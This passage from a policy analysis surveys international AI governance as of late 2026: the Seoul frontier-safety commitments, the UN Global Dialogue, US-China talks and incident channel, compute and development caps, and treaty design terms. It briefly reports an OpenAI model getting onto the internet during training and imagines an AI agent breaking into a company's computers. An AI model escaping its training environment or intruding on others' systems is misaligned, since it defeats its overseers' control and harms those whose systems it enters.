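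The EU's ratification of the convention probably changes very little inside the EU. Under a draft decision on EU Monitor, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and its other laws. Downs and his colleagues would call this a shallow commitment. A better test of the convention's effect will be whether a country without an AI law passes one in order to ratify.

### The Seoul commitments

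At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises to the British and South Korean governments about their most advanced models. Four more joined later. The promises are voluntary, but some are quite strong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main ones. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

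The companies also promised that, before the next summit in Paris, they would publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to EIN Presswire (2025). The UK government was still updating the list of signatories three days before the deadline, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The March 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists seven of the 20 companies as having published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves at most 11 companies that met the deadline.

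| | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | 11 | 12 |
| Published something narrower | 2 | 2 |
| Published neither | 7 | 6 |

Nvidia was the only company to move up in those nine months. METR's December list still included no framework from Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute or the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that several companies had begun publishing such documents in September 2023, so not all 12 frameworks can be attributed to the Seoul summit.

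In February 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original 16 companies against each component of the promise. It found that most had failed at least one, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both had published frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the field's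 immaturity explains only part of the gap.

The scores also measure only what companies wrote down. A company could be more careful than its framework requires, or could ignore the framework.

The most damaging findings concern the thresholds, which were central to the Seoul promise. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several judge their own risks relative to what competitors are doing. If two companies both do this, each can justify releasing a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous by pointing to a similar one the other has already released.

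The central promise of the Seoul commitments is hard to break because each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. For the 12 companies that published frameworks, the commitments look more like a control whose terms let the companies decide how much to do than one that nobody applied.

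Legislators have started to build on the frameworks, so their effect may outlast the pledge. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The frameworks gave both jurisdictions something to refer to, though they might have passed similar rules without the Seoul summit. California's approach also gives companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely, because a company that carries on can be fined if it wrote "we will pause" but probably not if it wrote "we may consider pausing".

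At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

At least two of the four companies later gave the institutes access to models before release. The British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model that November and of an OpenAI model in December. In 2026 the British institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. These cases do not show that all four companies provide access to every important model. Failures are hard to count because the public promise did not specify which models it covered or how long the testers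 would have.

### The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating a yearly meeting and an expert panel, both limited to non-military AI. The meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is for governments and other interested groups. The resolution scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not recommend particular policies.

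The mandate lets participants in the Dialogue discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, after which the chairs write a summary. It does not let the Dialogue adopt rules, check whether governments follow them or fund their implementation. Judged by its mandate, the Dialogue comes very close to what Dimitrov calls an empty institution. The one possible exception is that the chairs of the 2027 meeting are supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments about priorities, which will inform a review of an earlier UN agreement on digital technology.

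Defenders of the Dialogue can reply that most countries had lacked a chance to discuss AI governance. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Defenders can also point to climate policy, where governments set up a scientific panel in 1988 and agreed on a framework treaty four years later. They can argue that a stronger mandate would have had little chance, since the United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected global governance of AI by international bodies.

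The American position also counts against the idea that the Dialogue is a decoy, because a government that openly opposes international rules does not need a powerless forum to disguise its opposition. Better evidence for the idea would be governments rejecting a proposed AI treaty on the grounds that the Dialogue already exists.

The climate comparison is a little too optimistic, however. The UN's forum on forests also began as a place to talk, and there is still no forest treaty. According to The Loop, UN efforts on AI are unlikely to lead to a binding treaty. It compares them with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The countries with the most advanced AI could similarly stay out of whatever the Dialogue produces.

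### What the American and Chinese presidents agreed

The UN bodies and the Council of Europe's convention all leave out military AI, so the United States and China have had to discuss it directly. Their officials held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology and China objected to US restrictions. They did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

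When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' written accounts. The agreement was a political statement, with no inspections or further steps. It required little of the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in 2022. Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because the evidence would be inside the other's nuclear command system. But neither has an obvious reason to let a machine make that decision, so the statement may well hold without checks.

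Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. They talked about working together on safety standards but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The US trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls.

The US and Chinese governments made more progress in Washington that September. They announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a separate November dialogue on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a name Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" means fake.

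Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

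| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | From the American side only |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No agreement on AI | Chip controls did not come up |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel, and a dialogue in November | A new name for the technology |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | General support for keeping AI under control, in different words | Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI |

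The promise Bessent described is far broader than the one from Lima, since decisions to use nuclear weapons are extremely rare and armed forces could use AI in thousands of decisions a day. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear. An officer might approve every strike, or might switch on an air defence system in the morning and let it choose targets until evening, so both governments could accept the word and mean different things by it. The public record is also much weaker. A spoken promise can bind a state, but Bessent, a treasury secretary, was describing what two presidents had said to each other, which falls short of a promise from either country.

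### Does the incident channel work?

By early December 2026, there was no clear public evidence that the channel was operating. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue in November or whether the conversation in Shenzhen replaced it.

Before an announced channel can work, each government has to name an office that will answer at any hour, and the two have to agree roughly on what counts as an incident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's computers during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. American officials would have to decide how much to reveal about the model, perhaps before they understood what had happened themselves.

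Trump's remarks after the Washington summit suggest that this could be difficult. According to CBS News, he said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". A channel is still possible, since a government can warn a rival about an accident without explaining how its technology works. But if officials treat the remark as an instruction, they may share too little for the rival to believe a warning.

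The Cold War hotline is a rough guide to how long it takes to set up such a channel. American and Soviet officials signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line was working about ten weeks later. The same interval after the Washington summit ended in early December, so the AI channel is not yet badly late. But the 1963 agreement specified the equipment and cable route, and neither government has published anything comparable for the AI channel.

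A government can also refuse to use an existing channel during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China's foreign ministry said the two governments also agreed at the Washington summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. In an AI incident, whether that memorandum requires each side to answer calls will probably matter as much as the new channel.

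### What each side wanted

Trump wants to avoid a crisis, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to slow it down. In the Washington talks, his government also sought to secure steadier supplies of rare earths and sell American coal. CBS News reports that China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of coal a year for the next two years.

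China's goals are harder to read. Its short statement on the Washington summit covered AI, military communications and lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on regular contact between officials looked like an effort to stabilize the relationship. On this reading, AI was another subject on which the two governments could set up a working group.

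There is little sign that China was using AI safety to get American chips. According to Stan, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. It is also unclear whether China wants a slowdown, as Trump claims it does. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the AI industry's proposal to slow down as fearmongering. But Chinese officials may distrust a proposal from American companies that are ahead and still favour a limit that the two governments negotiate.

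The talks also let both presidents show their own citizens and other governments that they were taking the dangers of AI seriously. Iklé would have counted this among the side effects of negotiation. It doesn't mean the talks were insincere, but it does mean both governments could be satisfied with them even if they never sent a message through the channel.

### Which have failed, and which are too recent to judge

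An arrangement has failed if the people responsible did not act by its deadline or when the occasion to use it arose. One that has missed no deadline and is no slower than similar arrangements deserves more time. A few AI promises fit neither description because they are too vague for anyone to tell whether the parties kept them.

| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 | What would settle it |
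|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Too recent | Four more ratifications, or none by the end of 2027 |
| Seoul promise to publish frameworks | Failed for at least nine of 20 companies at the deadline | Already settled |
| Seoul promise to respect risk thresholds | Mostly too vague to judge | A company stops a model because it crossed a published threshold |
| Bletchley promise of pre-release access | Late, then partly kept | A public list of which models governments tested, and when |
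| UN Global Dialogue | Too recent, with no power to make rules | What the 2027 meeting produces |
| US–China AI dialogue of 2024 | Failed after one round | Already settled |
| US–China incident channel | Too recent | Named contacts and a test call |
| Human control of military decisions | Nothing in writing to carry out | A text that both governments publish |

The end-of-2027 date for the convention is a judgement, and some lawyers might allow longer. By then it would have been open for signature for more than three years, well beyond the time the cybercrime convention took to meet the same threshold.

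The 2024 dialogue is the most relevant warning for the new US–China talks. It also began after a meeting between the two countries' presidents, and the governments let it lapse without announcing that it was over. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, which gives their officials an early chance to show that the channel exists.

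## Would limits on AI compute or development go the same way?

Governments have not agreed on any limits on AI compute or model capability. Evidence about such limits must therefore come from older controls and from what companies and governments have said and done so far.

A limit on compute would cap hardware or its use, such as the number of chips a country may hold or the number of operations in a training run. A limit on development would cap what developers may build, or how fast, for example by making them wait between one model and the next. The argument that both would stall has four premises:

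1. Leaders gain from announcing a limit.
2. The costs come later and fall on powerful groups.
3. Nobody can check compliance without exposing secrets.
4. The prospect of a limit is worth something in other bargains.

If all four premises are true, a government gets credit for announcing a limit and can use it in negotiations until it takes effect. Putting the limit into effect means a domestic political fight over a rule whose effects are hard to confirm. But the premises fit some limits much better than others.

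### Who gains from announcing a limit

Heads of AI companies have been quicker than heads of government to call for limits on development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google agreed the same day, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic released new, cheaper models. This broke no promise, since Altman had explained that month that "pacing" did not mean stopping, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported. Leaders can earn praise for supporting a slowdown without specifying how large it should be.

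On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. The article still accepts that there was a real change, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

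OpenAI has also accepted a delay for the sake of caution. In September, an internal model got onto the internet during training, which it should not have been able to do, and the company then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. These pauses were short, but they are evidence against the idea that company leaders want only to announce limits, not follow them.

Presidents seem to gain less. Donald Trump, who has ruled out a slowdown, presumably expects more credit for a lead over China than for a limit on American developers. The compute limits that the US government has been keen to announce mostly restrict China's compute. The first premise therefore fits company pledges and controls on rivals better than it fits a treaty that would bind the country proposing it.

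### Who pays, and when

A cap on compute would hurt many companies that do not build AI models. Infobae reports that four of OpenAI's contracts for computing power commit it to paying about $710 billion over several years, roughly 14 times its yearly revenue at the current rate. When the Wall Street Journal reported in early December that this revenue had stalled, shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which sell OpenAI computing power, fell by 9.4% and 12%. South Korea's main share index lost 5%. If a rumour of slower growth can make share prices fall this much, a legal ceiling on data centres would have determined opponents in several countries.

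A limit on development would spare some of these companies, since data centres could stay busy running existing models. The developers might not lose much either if their competitors had to stop at the same point. Infobae reports that the companies say they lose business by slowing down alone but not by slowing down together. Customers might object to a joint slowdown. Six days after the September statements, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement that would hold back improvements to their products. Legislation could remove that legal risk, but Congress would have to pass it.

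The timing is much the same for both kinds of limit. A ceiling above anything developers have built does not restrict them when leaders announce it. Companies then keep signing contracts that assume they will grow past it, so opposition is likely to be strongest just before the ceiling starts to restrict them.

### What an inspector would see

Large data centres are hard to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that other governments could detect the construction needed for a project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks) from outside, without learning anything they could not already find out. Drawing on earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe, the paper says a technology is easiest to control when inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and when it is not closely integrated into the rest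 of the economy and the armed forces. A government could make control easier by keeping its largest training clusters separate from the computers that run its military AI.

Outsiders could check a limit on data centres and chips more easily than a limit on training runs, because a satellite can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also points out that outsiders can see this much only because leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, which may change.

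Limits on development would require inspectors to look at the research itself, which is difficult even when a company invites them in. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A Chinese inspector would presumably see less than an American non-profit did. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies here too, with commercial secrets to protect as well as military ones. METR's experience also suggests a partial remedy, in which an inspector whom both sides trust might report only whether a developer had crossed the limit.

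### What a prospective limit can buy

Washington has already suspended one control on compute, the Affiliates Rule, as part of a trade. There is no public evidence that Washington or Beijing has offered to slow its own developers in return for something else. Such an offer would be strange from an American president who regards a slowdown as a gift to China. The fourth premise is therefore strong for controls on a rival's compute but close to speculation for limits on development.

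Companies can also promise to slow down if everyone else does. Tech Trenches described an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one that "never has to be kept", since some rival will always refuse. That is too cynical if the pledge helps persuade the others, but a company does get credit for a conditional promise as soon as it makes one.

### Controls on rivals and controls at home

These differences suggest a narrower hypothesis, that governments apply controls on rivals more readily than controls on themselves. The American record on AI fits this fairly well. The US government has restricted Chinese access to advanced chips under successive presidents but has set no ceiling on what American companies may train.

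Supporters of a slowdown often defend putting chip controls before domestic limits. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down only by as much as it leads China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake it. If the lead were nine months and a new law delayed each generation of American models by 90 days, the lead would be gone after three generations unless China slowed down too. On this view, chip controls provide the time that a domestic limit then uses up.

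Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington who favoured tighter export controls for this reason. None had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet commentators kept saying that China was catching up. Qian attributes much of this to anxiety rather than measurement. If that is right, widening the lead will not produce a domestic limit, because the people who are worried will find another reason to wait.

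Some evidence already counts against the hypothesis. The United States gave up biological weapons and nuclear testing on its own, although it had little need for either by then. The European Union and California have imposed legal duties on developers under their own jurisdiction, mostly for planning and disclosure. The United States has also relaxed some controls on China, including the Affiliates Rule and limits on H200 chip sales, which suggests that governments may restrict rivals first but not very firmly.

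The difference may also be due to legal authority. An American president can issue an export control under existing law, while a ceiling on domestic training would probably need a new statute. If Congress created that power and officials still used only their powers over exports, reluctance would be the better explanation. The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if a government stopped one of its own leading developers while a foreign competitor remained free to continue. It would also be weakened if a government announced how large a lead it needed before slowing down, and then slowed down once it had that lead.

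### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Much of the pessimism about limits on AI comes from the failure to control atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe think the comparison is useful because both technologies rest on fast-moving science and prompted talk of arms races and existential risk. They also list many differences. The last column below is a judgement about what each difference means for limits on AI.

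| | Atomic energy, 1940s | AI, as of 2021 | Limits on AI should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder |
| Economic value | Unclear | Large and widespread | Harder |
| Visible danger | Two destroyed cities | Subtle or theoretical | Harder |
| Preventing accidents | More manageable | Difficult, because the systems adapt | Harder |
| Checking from outside | Easier | Harder | Harder |
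| Military value of having more | Levels off once a state can retaliate after an attack | No obvious plateau | Harder |
| Secrecy | Very high | Lower | Easier to monitor, but also to copy |
| What the great powers know about each other | Little | More | Easier |
| Conflict between the great powers | Nearly total | Less severe | Easier |

A nuclear power that can already destroy any attacker gains little from another hundred warheads, so it can accept a ceiling without much fear. The most important difference may be that AI has no such plateau. If a better model always brings a further military advantage, countries would have reason to fear a ceiling at any level.

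Parts of Zaidi and Dafoe's comparison between nuclear technology and AI are out of date. Leading developers now hide a great deal about how they train their models, as METR found at Anthropic, so the difference in secrecy is smaller than it was in 2021. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought nuclear supplies would be easier to control without disrupting industry. Nuclear controls would still cause less disruption, but only a few companies make advanced chips, while uranium turned out to be common.

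Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on how participants in the atomic talks behaved than on how the talks ended. Radical proposals quickly won official support, but much of it was shallow. The calls to slow AI in September 2026 also won agreement within a day, which is a reason for caution about how deep that agreement went.

### Three reasons the pattern might break

The concentrated chip supply is the most practical reason for optimism. Any one of 44 named states can block a treaty that needs them all to ratify it, while a few governments, including those of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could withhold advanced chips from almost anyone. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they would not have to worry much about a third country quickly building its own supply and overtaking them both. But the suppliers would still have to restrain themselves, because outsiders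 cannot withhold chips from the country that designs them. Concentration therefore helps more with controls on other countries than with a mutual limit.

A cap also has to keep working as developers learn to train better models with the same chips. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. A training limit set there would not have applied to those models. A limit on the total number of chips would be harder to avoid, but models could still improve every year under it.

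Katzke and Futerman question the assumption that each state would cheat if it could. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these beliefs are right, a race could provoke a war, lead to loss of control of the system, or give a few people the power to overthrow their own government. Each state should then prefer restraint by both sides to winning the race, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

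In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two figures the other way round, which would contradict the argument.) Let q be the chance that the other side holds back, and w what a state gets by racing alone. Restraint is the better choice if

10q ≥ wq + (1 − q), or q ≥ 1/(11 − w)

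If w, the value of racing alone, is 2, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the other will. Even quite poor inspections could provide that much confidence, and there would be little need for punishment. But the result depends heavily on w. If w is 9, the state needs 50% confidence. If w is above 10, the state would race even if it were certain that the other side was holding back, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

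The answer depends mainly on whether leaders believe that winning the race would itself be a disaster. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It treats both outcomes as equally bad, so it races. It would stop if inspections brought the 20% below 10%. A president who thought the risk of losing control was only 1% would want far better inspections, able to bring the 20% below 1%.

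Katzke and Futerman apply this only to superintelligence, and think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The companies that talk about superintelligence sell each step towards it to ordinary customers, so inspectors might struggle to tell where the civilian product ends and the superintelligence project begins.

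A shared scare could change what leaders believe. There is some evidence of this inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time the company devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But for a scare to lead to limits, a government would have to blame the technology rather than its rival. If officials in Beijing mistook an American accident for an attack, they would probably speed up their own AI development.

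The effect of a scare may also wear off, as President Truman's interest in atomic control did within a year of Hiroshima. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" beforehand, which would give them the legal, technical and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work. Leaders who decided to stop could then do so before the effect of the scare wore off. But governments would have to pay for the preparations while they were still unconvinced that they would need them.

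### What a delay costs

Delay is more damaging to limits on AI than it was to most older controls. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) finds that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software work, and the best public models now reach about 27 hours. If the trend continued, task length would grow by a factor of 2<sup>t/3.6</sup> during a delay of t months.

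| Delay | Growth in task length | 27 hours becomes | A delay of about this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 58 hours | Notice given to exporters under the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours | First suspension of the Affiliates Rule |
| 24 months | 102 times | 2,700 hours | Slightly less than the Council of Europe convention has waited so far |

A fixed ceiling at k times today's level would last 3.6 × log₂k months if task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months. If negotiators set the ceiling at ten times the current task length, which seems generous, developers would reach it after one year. Their models would be at ten times the ceiling when the treaty entered into force, if that took two years.

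The treaty would then require developers to withdraw systems that customers were already using, instead of preventing them from building those systems. States find withdrawal much harder to accept, as the Soviet response to SALT II showed. Negotiators could set the ceiling much higher, but that might permit the systems they feared. They could also let it rise with the technology, but someone would have to decide how fast, and every revision would reopen the argument.

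Task length does not measure compute, because it can grow when developers find better algorithms or train models differently, as well as when they use more chips. A hundredfold increase in task length does not mean a hundredfold increase in chips, or in danger. A cap on a country's chips would not go out of date at the rate in the table, although what developers could do with those chips would keep changing.

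The trend may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data show much shorter task lengths in real research and a gap between forecasts and reality that widens every month.

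OpenAI's figures support the point about level. In October, its agents completed only 46% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks estimated at four to eight hours, up from 13%. But the agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate probably more than doubled in seven months. With a doubling time of seven months, that length would grow roughly elevenfold during a two-year delay, instead of a hundredfold, which is still enough to make most fixed ceilings obsolete before a treaty took effect.

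### An argument over the yardstick

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safeguards improved, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. To cross the first, they would have to show they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said that it had lost ground because of its own pause in September, and that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind. Infobae points out that the proposal contained no number, deadline or referee.

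It did suggest a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued a week earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69 in natural logarithms and a perplexity of 2.

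Pachocki argues that new abilities keep appearing as loss falls. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit on loss might therefore stop developers before they reached a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

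Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said he was eager to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he saw three problems with basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks and can greatly improve it without changing its loss. IT之家 gives the loss figures he used for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

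| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also objects, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong goals.

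Pachocki had already conceded some of this. He acknowledges in his essay that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, that developers use different test data, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Both men want to use several measures together, so their positions are closer than the headlines suggested. The exchange was only 12 days old when Kaplan replied, so it would be unfair to call the proposal stalled.

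An agreement to limit AI development could stall even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose one developer is ahead in pretraining and another in reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would stop the first developer before the second, and a limit on overall capability would probably do the opposite. Each has an honest technical objection to the measure that would stop it first. If they combine the measures, they will have the same disagreement over how much each one counts. Governments would face this problem too, with less understanding of the technical details and more at stake.

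The alternatives have their own problem with secrecy. Kaplan would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is closer to the danger that worries both companies. But a month earlier, Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence on that subject. OpenAI's loss figures are easier to publish, but they come from tests on its private code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify them. If OpenAI released the code as a shared test, competitors could train on it and improve their scores without building a better model.

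Amodei's own proposal partly avoids the argument by setting a waiting period instead of a limit on ability. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) describes a law under which developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop AI further. A regulator can count days without knowing a model's loss, but it would still have to decide which models were "much more capable" and check that nobody inside the company was using one early.

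## Treaty terms meant to secure implementation

Negotiators cannot control elections or legislatures, but they can decide how much a treaty depends on them. Older agreements contain several terms that keep one reluctant party from stopping the others, and researchers have copied some of these into draft treaties on AI. Such terms do not help if the negotiators want nothing to happen, because the negotiators write them.

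### Who has to ratify

The simplest way to keep national legislatures from stopping a treaty is to let it take effect after only a few ratifications. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft text, would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. No single country could block it, but two countries with no large data centres could bring it into force, and the cap would then not bind the United States or China.

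Weighted thresholds are meant to avoid this by requiring the ratifying countries to account for a minimum share of the problem. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, refused to ratify, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004. The Paris Agreement needed ratification by 55 countries responsible for 55% of world emissions, and it entered into force within 11 months of its adoption. The formulas were similar, so the difference in speed probably came from how much the largest emitters wanted each treaty.

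An AI treaty could be set to take effect once the countries that have joined it hold a certain share of the world's advanced chips. If one country held half of the chips, any threshold above 50% would give it a veto, and a lower one could let the treaty take effect without it. A good threshold stops minor countries from blocking a treaty, but it cannot make up for a superpower's refusal to join.

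### Starting early

Provisional application lets governments carry out a treaty while their legislatures are still deciding whether to ratify it. The most successful case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied provisionally from 1948, expecting a new International Trade Organization to take it over. In 1950 President Truman gave up asking Congress to approve that organisation, but the provisional agreement governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. In return for starting early, governments could keep older laws that conflicted with parts of the agreement and could leave at 60 days' notice.

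Provisional application would suit some AI measures better than others. A president might be able to exchange lists of large data centres under existing powers, but a limit on domestic AI training would probably need a new law. Legislators who thought the president was bypassing them might also oppose the treaty more strongly.

Verification is often left for later, but a preparatory body can start setting it up before a treaty takes effect. One such body has built most of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Another recruited and trained inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention, who began visiting sites within months of its entry into force in 1997. Members have to pay for this work without knowing whether the treaty will ever take effect, and some may present their spending as a substitute for ratifying.

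### Exchanging obligations in steps

The atomic energy talks stalled partly over who would go first. Matched steps reduce that problem by dividing a large risk into small ones.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, would each gain 10 points from a working limit on AI training, but would each lose 6 points in secrecy and freedom to train models by complying. If A complies fully first and B follows, A gains 4 points overall. If B does nothing, A loses 6. A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will follow, so its expected result from going first is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2, and it refuses to start. B has the same doubts about A.

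In this example, states A and B divide their treaty obligations into four steps. A state loses 1.5 points when it takes a step and gains 2.5 points once both states have taken it. After A takes a step, B has 60 days to match it. If B doesn't, A undoes the step and recovers 1 of the 1.5 points it lost.

| Step | What each state does | How it can undo the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists its largest data centres | Stops updating the list |
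| 2 | Lets the other side count the chips there | Withdraws access |
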